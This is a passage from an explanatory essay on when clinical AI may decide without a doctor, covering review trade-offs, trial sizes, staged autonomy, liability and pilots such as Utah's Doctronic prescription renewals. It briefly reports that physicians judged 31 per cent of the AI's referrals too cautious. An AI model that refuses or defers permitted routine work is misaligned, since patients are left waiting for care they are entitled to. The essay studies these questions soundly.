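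Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no such loss among doctors at a single centre over three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. The doctors' unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and those who were already good at it improved, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Some of the AI's developers worked on the study. At Penda, too, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed steady among those who didn't. The first group may have learned better medicine, or may partly have learned to write notes that avoid a red response.

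Whether AI erodes doctors' skill is therefore unsettled, and probably depends on whether they keep practising it. If AI does erode their skill, the effect on review could be large. Suppose the doctor in the first example now corrected 45 per cent of the AI's errors instead of 60, and wrongly changed 8 per cent of its correct outputs instead of 5. Review would then help only if the AI was wrong in more than about 15 per cent of cases, twice the original threshold. The doctor would also be less able to take over if the AI failed.

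### Rare and repeated errors

Review can be worthwhile even when it increases the total number of errors, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, and 10 of those 200 errors would kill or permanently injure someone. The doctor in the first example would prevent 6 of these 10 serious errors, but minor errors would rise from 190 to 566, or about 63 more for each serious error prevented. If the additional errors are mostly repeat blood tests and needless appointments, many participants would think this a good trade.

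The benefit depends on the doctor's own errors being minor. The doctor adds 490 errors in this example, and if just over 1 per cent of them were as serious as the AI's worst, the benefit would disappear. A board therefore needs to know how serious the reviewers' mistakes are as well as how many they make. The trials described here mostly report average scores, which don't show how serious individual mistakes were. Penda's trial found no safety problem but was too small to detect rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

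Review can also stop a fault that would otherwise affect many patients. One expert the Science Media Centre consulted about the colonoscopy study noted that a biased AI could make its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. Suppose an update causes an AI to overlook a dangerous drug interaction, and each reviewer has only a 10 per cent chance of noticing the mistake. Any one patient is poorly protected, but after 29 such cases there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one reviewer has noticed. If that reviewer can have the system switched off, the fault will not affect later patients. The formula does not include this benefit because it treats each decision separately. The benefit would be smaller if all the reviewers had the same blind spot, or if they corrected the output without telling anyone.

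Neither benefit requires a doctor to reconsider every diagnosis. In the supervised AMIE study in Boston, the physicians watched for a short list of dangers and otherwise let the conversation continue. A reviewer with similarly narrow powers might catch the same 6 of the 10 disasters while wrongly interfering with, say, 0.2 per cent of correct decisions instead of 5 per cent. That would add about 20 errors instead of 490. None of the trials described here compared such a limited veto with ordinary review.

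## What should AI have to show before it decides alone?

A doctor who reviews every decision can make a good AI's results worse, so an ethics board may sometimes protect participants better by letting the AI act alone. Proposals usually require the AI to first show better judgement than the people it would replace. A research team can't test this until it has decided whom to compare the AI with and what counts as better.

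### Better than whom?

Whether an AI passes a test against doctors can depend on which doctors it is compared with. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) cites an analysis of 83 studies in which generative AI was about as accurate as non-expert physicians but significantly less accurate than experts. The same AI could therefore have passed a test against junior doctors and failed one against consultants. Those models are now old, and newer ones have beaten generalists on difficult written cases.

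For ordinary care, the average clinician is usually a fairer standard for an AI than the best clinician, whom few patients see. In a trial, the natural comparison is with the investigators who would otherwise make the decisions at those sites, and they may know the disease far better than the average doctor.

A study also needs enough of these doctors. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol objects that the comparison group for the emergency-care system MIRA included only four board-certified physicians. If doctors' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of four doctors has a standard error of 5 points, however many cases each of them diagnosed. The true average for the profession could plausibly be as much as 10 points higher or lower.

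Sometimes the realistic alternative to the AI is no doctor at all. John Whyte of the American Medical Association asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Most people with a cardiologist nearby would say no, but someone several hours from the nearest doctor might say yes, because the AI would only have to be better than waiting. This argument seldom applies in research, since a trial must have a qualified investigator, but it may apply when a participant reports a side effect at 3 a.m.

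An AI that would replace a doctor should be compared mainly with a doctor who uses the AI, because a hospital that owns a good AI can also give it to its staff. Chess suggests that AI may take much longer to outperform people who use it than to outperform people working alone. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and AI alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers by 2017. If AI surpassed those teams close to 2017, they remained the strongest players for about a decade after unaided humans had stopped winning.

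Emanuel and colleagues think medicine is already approaching the later stage. They cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone. A trial could test this directly by comparing doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone.

Requiring AI to outperform doctors is also stricter than the standard for new doctors, who have to be competent but not better than existing doctors. Being stricter with AI is reasonable because one fault can affect every site in a trial, but that risk better justifies requiring strong evidence about serious faults than requiring a higher average score.

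### Better at what?

Ranji uses a distinction that Avedis Donabedian, a pioneer of research on healthcare quality, drew between the structures, processes and outcomes of care. Diagnosing correctly and following guidelines are processes. Ranji argues, against Emanuel and colleagues, that hospitals have spent decades improving processes that turned out to do little for patients. His example is the Penda Health trial in Kenya, where AI improved the clinicians' records but had no measurable effect on treatment failure.

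Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care, according to Medical Economics. The patients took the doses, so this evidence is closer to health outcomes than a test of the AI's recommendations alone, but the trial didn't show that they had fewer heart attacks or lived longer.

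An AI can also make fewer errors than doctors but cause more serious harm. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, doctors make 150 diagnostic errors, of which 20 cause serious harm, while an AI makes 80 errors, of which 25 cause serious harm. A board that asked only for "superior judgement" would have no way to choose between the AI and the doctors.

A better requirement would be that the AI improves an outcome patients care about and is no worse than doctors, within a small margin, at avoiding serious harm. The researchers would have to name both outcomes before the trial begins, so that they could not pick the ones with the most favorable results afterwards.

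The answer will also differ from task to task. Emanuel and colleagues concede that physicians matched or beat AI in a few studies since 2024, for instance at diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. An AI that has been shown to be fit to adjust blood-pressure drugs alone would still need separate evidence before it could diagnose heart rhythms alone.

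### Superiority or non-inferiority?

A board could require the AI to be better than the comparator, or only non-inferior, as in the insulin trial with young people. For either standard, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

The expected rates of serious error are p₁ and p₂. In a superiority trial, d is the difference between them. In a non-inferiority trial, d is the distance between the expected result and the margin, the largest shortfall allowed. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of success at the usual two-sided 5 per cent significance level if the expected rates are right.

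| What the trial has to show | Doctors' error rate | AI's true error rate | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is better | 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| The AI is not worse by 1 point or more | 2% | 2% | 3,100 |
| The AI is not worse by half a point or more | 2% | 2% | 12,300 |
| The AI is not worse by 1 point or more | 2% | 1% | 580 |

Non-inferiority is easy to show only when the AI is better than the doctors, though people often assume it is the easier standard. If the AI is only as good as the doctors, showing non-inferiority takes more patients than showing that a better AI halves their errors. Both trials have to detect a gap of one percentage point, but errors are more common in the non-inferiority trial, so chance has more effect on its result.

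The margin also deserves more attention than it usually gets. If doctors make serious errors with 2 per cent of patients, even a one-point margin would allow an AI with a rate of almost 3 per cent, or up to 100 additional serious errors in 10,000 patients. Nobody should accept this unless the AI has some other benefit that makes up for it.

Non-inferiority is a reasonable standard when the AI has another clear advantage, such as an answer within minutes instead of weeks, and when someone can correct its mistakes in time. Adjusting a slow-acting blood-pressure drug might qualify. Superiority is the better standard when a mistake is irreversible, or when the only benefit of removing the doctor is to save the sponsor money. It is also better when the doctors in the comparison perform poorly, because an AI could be non-inferior to them and still provide bad care.

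### No harm in 300 cases

Developers often report that their AI caused no harm in a few hundred cases. By the rule of three, if none of n patients were harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 300 patients, that is 1 per cent.

The rule comes from the chance that n patients in a row all escape harm, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true rate of harm is p. At a rate of 1 per cent, 300 patients in a row would escape harm about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so a rate much above 1 per cent is hard to believe after 300 patients without harm. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients without harm. If one of the 300 patients is harmed, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 1.6 per cent.

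The rule holds only if the researchers would have noticed any harm and future patients resemble those in the study. A study of 300 healthy volunteers in their twenties would provide little evidence of how the AI would treat an 80-year-old with heart failure.

### A better average and a worse subgroup

Suppose an AI makes about half as many serious errors as doctors overall but does badly with people who have kidney disease:

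| Patients | Number | Doctors' serious errors | AI's serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | 9,000 | 180 (2%) | 72 (0.8%) |
| Kidney disease | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 40 (4%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 112 (1.1%) |

A trial with 2,300 patients in each group would probably find the AI superior. But only about 230 people in each group would have kidney disease, and among them the doctors would make roughly 5 serious errors and the AI roughly 9. The trial would have only about a one in four chance of detecting this difference. It would need about 1,140 people with kidney disease in each group to have an 80 per cent chance.

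The University of Washington asks its board to consider whether AI-driven decisions disproportionately affect underrepresented groups, and treats this as part of the federal requirement to select participants fairly. A board could therefore ask a team to recruit more people from groups in which the AI is likely to fail. If the AI does fail in one of these groups, the team can send that group to a doctor and still use the AI for others. In this example, sending everyone with kidney disease to a doctor would reduce total errors from 112 to 92.

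### What happens to the proof when the model changes?

By the time a large trial ends, the developer may have released several newer versions of the AI. The trial's result doesn't automatically apply to those versions, because an update can fix common mistakes and introduce a rare, dangerous one.

Repeating the whole trial after each update would be impractical, and refusing all updates would leave participants with an outdated model. A compromise is to run the old and new versions on stored cases and examine only the cases in which they decide differently. If the versions disagree in 3 per cent of 10,000 cases, experts need to judge only 300. This works well for a model that reads records, but less well for a chatbot, because a new version may ask questions that the stored conversation doesn't answer.

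Researchers should also compare each version with the original standard, not just with the previous one. If each update is allowed to be up to one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could raise the rate of serious errors from 2 per cent to nearly 7 per cent without any version failing its test.

A model that worked well when it was tested can perform worse later, even if the model itself hasn't changed, because patients, drugs and hospital practice change. Washington calls this performance drift and expects researchers to have a way to detect it.

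### Can an AI earn autonomy without having it?

Strictly speaking, researchers can prove that an AI acts safely alone only by letting it act alone, so a board cannot get that proof in advance. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that rules on liability, regulation and payment already limit how far anyone can test AI acting alone in live care.

Drug research has the same problem, since the first person to take a new drug does so without proof that it is safe in humans. Researchers deal with this by taking small risks first. AI could earn autonomy in a similar way:

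| Stage | Who decides | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The doctor, without seeing the AI's choice | How often they disagree, and whose choice experts prefer | How patients would have fared on the AI's choice |
| Approval of each case | The doctor, after seeing the AI's choice | How patients fare with the two together | How patients would fare with the AI alone |
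| After-the-fact review | The AI, with a later check by a person | What happens when the AI's decisions take effect | How patients would fare if nobody checked |
| Limited autonomy | The AI, within fixed limits | How patients within those limits fare | Whether the AI is safe outside them, or causes very rare harms |

Silent running is an efficient way to compare an AI's judgement with a doctor's, because both assess the same patients. If their errors are unrelated, detecting a fall in the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent would take about 2,300 patients in total, instead of 4,600 if they assessed separate groups. Silent running reveals much less about outcomes. Suppose an AI and the doctors choose the same dose of a blood-pressure drug for 90 per cent of participants. Researchers will see how that dose worked, but for these participants it makes no difference who decides. The other 10 per cent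 all get the doctor's dose, so researchers can't see how the AI's dose would have worked.

Once doctors can see the AI's choices, researchers could concentrate on the cases where the two disagree. If both doses are within accepted practice, the trial could randomly assign the participant to one of them. Suppose the doctor's choice leads to a serious error in 15 per cent of these disagreements and the AI's choice in 5 per cent. The trial would then need only about 275 disagreements, which would arise among roughly 2,750 participants. This largely avoids the circularity, because the AI's choice can take effect where it differs from the doctor's, after a doctor has confirmed that it is not reckless. But the result applies only to an AI whose choices a doctor checks in this way.

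With after-the-fact review, no one checks the AI's decision before it takes effect. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) compares this to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. Such review suits decisions that a person can still reverse, such as a small dose change that a doctor reads about the next morning.

Under limited autonomy, the AI might adjust doses alone, but only within a set range and only for adults with healthy kidneys. A careful team would still randomly assign 5 per cent of participants to doctors. Otherwise the team would soon have no current comparison group and would not notice if the AI became worse than the doctors it had replaced.

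These stages resemble a doctor's training, and Eric Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed a licensing system for clinical AI. According to Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel support the idea, particularly for AI that carries out tasks without supervision, and want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about how good AI alone will be. Wachter expects it to be medicine's "economy class", a view Emanuel rejects in a JAMA essay. They can both support licensing because it doesn't require settling that dispute first.

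### Who answers for a mistake?

Some philosophers would not let an AI decide alone even if it passed every stage. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that accuracy is not enough because doctors settle disagreements by exchanging reasons. A doctor can question a colleague, point out something the colleague overlooked, and change their own mind or the colleague's, whereas an AI gives an answer based on patterns in data. A doctor who rejects that answer has to justify overruling a very accurate system without being able to show where it went wrong, and a doctor who simply accepts it has not made a diagnosis they can answer for.

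Kempt and Nagel compare this to a colleague who gives a conflicting second opinion and then dies before anyone can discuss it. They argue that the first doctor could not simply adopt that opinion, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. The comparison is less persuasive than they intend, because many patients would want their doctor to take a brilliant colleague's last note very seriously. Language models can also now give reasons and respond to objections, which few diagnostic systems could do in 2021, although those reasons can mislead.

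One proposed solution is a "rule of disagreement", under which the AI never decides alone. If the AI contradicts the doctor's diagnosis, a second doctor must give an opinion. If it confirms the diagnosis, nothing more needs to happen.

Whether the rule would reduce errors depends on how often doctors make the same mistakes. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, each doctor is wrong in 15 per cent of cases, and the AI is wrong in 5 per cent. If all their errors are unrelated, the rule would require a second doctor in 18.5 per cent of cases, and the final error rate would be about 3.5 per cent, which is better than the AI alone. But a difficult case can mislead both doctors. If the second doctor repeats the first one's mistake half the time, the final error rate rises to about 8 per cent. The rule beats the AI alone only if the second doctor repeats the mistake less than about a quarter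 of the time.

The argument from responsibility also assumes that a doctor in the loop is responsible for the decision. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that many philosophers hold people morally responsible for a decision only if they had control over it and understood it well enough. A doctor who approves hundreds of opaque outputs a day may meet neither condition. If so, requiring the doctor's signature would put the blame on someone who was not in control.

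*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* adds that a clinician's accountability cannot pass to a system that is incapable of ethical judgement. This seems right, but it could pass to other people, such as the principal investigator, who chooses the AI, sets its limits and can switch it off, and the developer, who knows most about its faults. Kempt and Nagel consider a similar reply that compares AI to drugs, for which society tolerates some unexplained risk and relies on compensation rules. They think this reply doesn't settle what to do when a doctor and an AI disagree about a particular patient. This problem is real for a doctor working with an AI, but it hardly arises when the AI has sole authority over a narrow task.

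Emanuel himself regards liability as unresolved, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026). However accurate an AI is, a board could require a named person or institution to accept responsibility for its decisions before it acts alone in a trial. The board could also require that person or institution to offer the kind of no-fault compensation that Allen and colleagues suggest for AI in consent.

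### Can patients trust an AI?

In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley argues that patients can rely on an AI but cannot trust it. His example is a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave the house at nine every Monday but doesn't trust her, because he isn't counting on her goodwill and she owes him nothing. A patient who has seen the same doctor for 15 years does trust the doctor, who has an obligation to try to help. An AI has no goodwill, and nobody could sensibly blame it for a fatal misdiagnosis.

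Mainz (2023) argues in *Medical AI* that Hatherley's conclusion does not follow from every philosophical account of trust. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, instead try to base trust on an algorithm's reliability. A patient could also accept Hatherley's whole account of trust and still choose the system less likely to kill them.

Part of the disagreement can be tested. Hatherley notes that patients who trust their doctor are more willing to reveal sensitive information, follow treatment and take part in research. If participants hide their drinking from an AI or stop taking the pills it prescribes, their health should suffer, and a trial that measures health outcomes will show it. But a trial cannot measure any value a trusting relationship has in itself. Participants may reasonably disagree about how much that matters, which is a reason to let them choose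 a doctor where possible.

### What if the patient wants something else?

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a case in which accuracy alone can't settle the decision. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A hypothetical AI with a record as good as doctors' recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor would rather monitor the patient closely without treatment. The patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is worried about bleeding.

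Untreated clots in the lung can be fatal, but clots this small may not always need treatment, and the guidelines leave the choice open. Two patients with identical scans could reasonably choose differently, because one might most fear another clot and the other another bleed. Pozzi and colleagues point out that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment recommendations than for diagnoses. An AI that picked the treatment with the best average survival could be wrong for a particular patient without making a factual mistake.

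They also cite a worry that doctors who defer to a superior AI could become paternalistic. The worry is sound, but it doesn't mean that a doctor has to decide. An AI could ask the patient about bleeding, which some doctors never do, then explain both options and act on the answer. Researchers would need to test this ability separately from diagnosis, for instance by checking whether patients with different priorities get different recommendations.

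In a trial, much of this choice comes earlier. The protocol may fix the treatment for everyone, so participants express their values mainly by joining, refusing or leaving. An AI that adjusts doses within a protocol raises the problem much less than one that decides whether someone should continue in the trial.

### Does the AI have to explain itself?

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, argue that an opaque algorithm creates problems even when it is accurate. Doctors who can't tell why it reached a diagnosis can't judge how reliable that diagnosis is. They may respond by playing safe, which can lead to worse diagnosis, and it becomes less clear who is accountable. Grote and Berens do not regard any of these problems as a "knockout argument" against medical AI. The concern about playing safe also applies mainly to doctors working with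 an AI. It could even support letting AI do some tasks alone, since a doctor who isn't involved can't become defensive.

The philosopher Alex John London, whom Hatherley quotes as a defender of accuracy, replies that medicine often works without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. Doctors have also done great harm by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer spread, until trials showed the theory was wrong. London calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice" and concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation.

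In the best-known counterexample, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than simpler models but rated patients with asthma as low risk. Their risk was low only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If an AI had used this prediction to send them home, some would probably have died. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose workings they could see and correct.

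London replies that the network's prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested. He therefore wants each system restricted to the specific tasks for which it has proved accurate, and tested against standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. The example also shows why silent running may not be enough to justify letting an AI decide alone. A prediction can be correct while doctors are in charge and become false when the AI takes over, because the doctors' care helped make it correct.

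Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability against the charge that prioritizing it is a "lethal prejudice". *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. That distinction makes sense because nobody is there to notice when an autonomous system does something absurd. An explanation also helps after an accident, when a team has to find out whether the same thing could happen to the next participant.

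*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation, produced after the output, can help people understand how a system behaves. A board could reasonably ask that an AI acting alone record what information it used and what would have changed its decision. It would be harder to justify rejecting a system because nobody could explain every step when that system had halved serious errors in a good trial.

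### When keeping the doctor causes harm

The opposite argument is that withholding a better decision-maker harms participants. If an AI makes serious errors with 1 per cent of patients and doctors make them with 2 per cent, leaving decisions to doctors leads to 100 more serious errors per 10,000 patients. Kempt and Nagel acknowledge the force of this argument, even though they reject full autonomy.

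Existing rules give the argument some support. One of the federal criteria that the University of Washington applies requires researchers to minimise risks to participants by using procedures that fit a sound study design and don't expose people to unnecessary risk. Boards have normally read this as a reason to keep a doctor in charge. If good trials showed that the AI was safer alone, the same criterion would give boards a reason to ask researchers why a doctor was still approving each decision.

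The argument works only after someone has shown that the AI is better. Those who make it may also have a financial interest in it. Neal Khosla, who co-wrote the JAMA essay with Vinod Khosla, runs Curai Health, a healthcare company in which Vinod Khosla has invested.

Waiting for proof from a trial does less harm than it may seem. If the AI halves the rate of serious errors from 2 to 1 per cent, a trial with 2,300 patients per group would mean about 23 more serious errors among the patients assigned to doctors than if the AI had treated them. If hospitals skipped the trial and the AI raised the rate to 3 per cent, 100,000 patients would suffer about 1,000 additional serious errors.

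After a convincing trial, continuing to require a doctor's approval for every decision would need its own justification, such as a group of patients the AI had not been tested on or a kind of harm too rare for the trial to detect. A board could drop that requirement for the tasks and patients in the trial and still require a named person to monitor the results and switch the AI off if necessary.

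## Where may AI already act without a clinician?

Regulators have already let AI make a few medical decisions alone, and they did not wait for a trial showing it was better than doctors. The oldest well-known US example is a test for diabetic eye disease that the FDA authorised in 2018.

### A test for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices anything. IDx-DR, which Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, looks for this damage in photographs taken at a primary care clinic. Without a clinician reading the photographs first, it reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should be tested again in a year.

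Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the decisive study in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten clinics. Clinic staff with no experience of photographing retinas ran the system after four hours of training. Specialist photographers also took more detailed images of the same eyes, and graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin assessed these without knowing the AI's result. The trial used the graders' assessments as the correct answers.

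The researchers set in advance that the AI had to detect more than 85 per cent of people with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 82.5 per cent of those without it (specificity). Of the 819 people with complete results, it detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease (87 per cent) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90 per cent).

The paper calls these fixed thresholds "superiority endpoints" because the AI had to exceed them, but the trial did not compare the AI with practising doctors. The AI might well have outperformed them, since Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected only 33 to 73 per cent of cases when judged against a similar standard, but those studies involved different patients. The trial was also too small to measure the AI's sensitivity precisely, and the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 82 per cent.

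Of the 581 people cleared by the AI to wait a year for their next test, 25 had the disease. These misses are tolerable mainly because the disease usually progresses slowly, so the next test has a good chance of catching it. Many people with diabetes also skip their eye examinations, so without the AI they would often have no test. In a 2024 randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues, every young person offered the AI test at a diabetes clinic completed it, while 22 per cent of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months.

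Since 2019, American Medical Association policy has been that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses and carry insurance. Digital Diagnostics has agreed to do so, which makes responsibility clearer here than in most of the later cases.

### Chest X-rays with nothing to report

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained EU certification for ChestLink, which reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist if it rates the image as normal with high confidence. Every other X-ray goes to a radiologist. A hospital first runs the software on its past X-rays, then has people check its reports, and only then lets it report alone.

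In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99.1 per cent, whereas the radiologists' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in 72.3 per cent. Some of that difference is probably harmless, because radiologists may leave out a minor or long-known change. ChestLink achieved its high score by flagging most of the normal X-rays too. It cleared only 120 of those 429, so a radiologist would still have had to read more than nine in ten of all the images.

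ChestLink would have signed off 130 X-rays, including 10 abnormal ones it missed. One of those 10 had a critical finding. In a 2024 study of a different AI tool, Plesner and colleagues found that the AI's misses were on average more serious than the radiologists'. A hospital that compared only the number of misses would not have noticed this difference.

A European hospital still has some responsibility when it uses a certified AI system. A 2013 EU directive on radiation safety requires a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for each medical X-ray, including evaluating the result. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and do not require an injured patient to prove that the maker was negligent.

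### Prescription renewals in Utah

LumineticsCore and ChestLink only read images. In Utah, the company Doctronic wants its AI to renew prescriptions, which normally requires a licensed prescriber. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not technically allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

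The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic's AI to renew a clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the pill bottle and the pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It approves the renewal if the answers fit the guidelines; otherwise, a physician takes over.

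The agreement reduces physician review in three steps. A physician checks each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician checks every decision afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with its AI, but sets no pass mark and does not require the AI to be better than doctors. In its application, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. But diagnosing a new patient is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe.

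The first phase was also short for the number of drugs it covered. Doctronic could renew about 190 drugs, so 250 patients would have averaged little more than one per drug. According to Utah's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the pilots, each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval. The state has also removed butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The original list also included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which shows how wide a range of drugs "routine" renewals can cover.

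### What the first results show

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and that reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28 per cent of cases to physicians, who considered 31 per cent of those referrals too cautious.

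By a more flattering measure, at least one physician approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information. The state counted a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it, so the second review could only raise the figure. A fairer test would also have sent a sample of the approved renewals to a second physician, who might have objected to some.

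The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, describes the result differently, saying that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. That is reassuring, but agreement with physicians cannot show that an AI is better than they are. If the AI noticed a drug interaction the physician had missed, the disagreement would count against it.

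Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the state has begun an independent evaluation. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the AI benefited patients.

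Seven months into the best-known American pilot of AI prescribing, physicians were still approving every prescription renewal, so it remained a human-in-the-loop system. The agreement's first year ended in October 2026, and the pilot could continue only if the office extended it.

### Doctors object

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April it recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It argued that each renewal requires a clinical reassessment, because a patient may have developed side effects or may no longer need the drug. The state refused, saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. According to News From The States, the state could change or cancel the pilot if the AI missed its safety benchmarks. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

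The board compared the AI with a careful doctor who reconsiders the treatment, whereas Doctronic compared it with ordinary practice, arguing in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If the company is right, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than ordinary practice and still fall short of what the board expects from a doctor. Nobody has measured this, because the pilot has no comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way.

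The American College of Physicians objected to the next phases more than to the current one. It argued, soundly, that agreement rates alone do not establish that the AI is safe to use independently. Most renewals are appropriate, so an AI that approved every request might agree with physicians most of the time and still miss the few patients the drug was harming.

Liability is also less clear than the state suggests. Every renewal carries a physician's name, patients keep their right to sue, and the company must insure itself. In its published answers, the state maintains that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". But in the agreement, Utah's licensing division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, as long as that physician has no direct contact with the patient. The name on the prescription therefore guarantees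 less personal accountability than a patient might expect. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts had not yet worked out whether the company would bear the responsibility a doctor normally does (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

### From renewals to new prescriptions

Mello had also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to a system after its approval with less scrutiny than the original received (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). Utah itself has widened what AI may do, though through separate agreements. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported three new pilots in October, covering acne treatment, further prescription renewals and pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's acne pilot is the state's first in which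 AI issues initial prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). At that point, the state's only published results from Doctronic came from renewals that physicians had checked.

Nolla's conditions are much stricter than Doctronic's were. The AI may prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, and only to adults whose acne is mild enough and who are not pregnant or breastfeeding. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Nolla can apply to move to weekly review after the fact once the AI has agreed with the physicians in at least 95 per cent of cases and has missed no "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, in hundreds of cases. Any severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and returns the whole system to full human review.

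Doctronic would fail Nolla's 95 per cent test if judged by the first physician's opinion (91 per cent) but pass by the more generous count (97 per cent), so a pass mark needs a rule for counting disagreements. Even 300 cases without a missed hard stop would, by the rule of three, be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 1 per cent.

### Laws that require a person

Illinois has gone in the opposite direction from Utah. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make therapeutic decisions. They must also review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

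The Act makes no exception for an AI that has done well in a trial. In a 2025 randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among users of a therapy chatbot called Therabot, more than in the control group. The control group was on a waiting list, and staff monitored the conversations, so the trial did not show that a chatbot can replace a therapist. A research team in Illinois would have to ask its lawyers whether enrolling participants in such a trial counts as offering therapy to the public.

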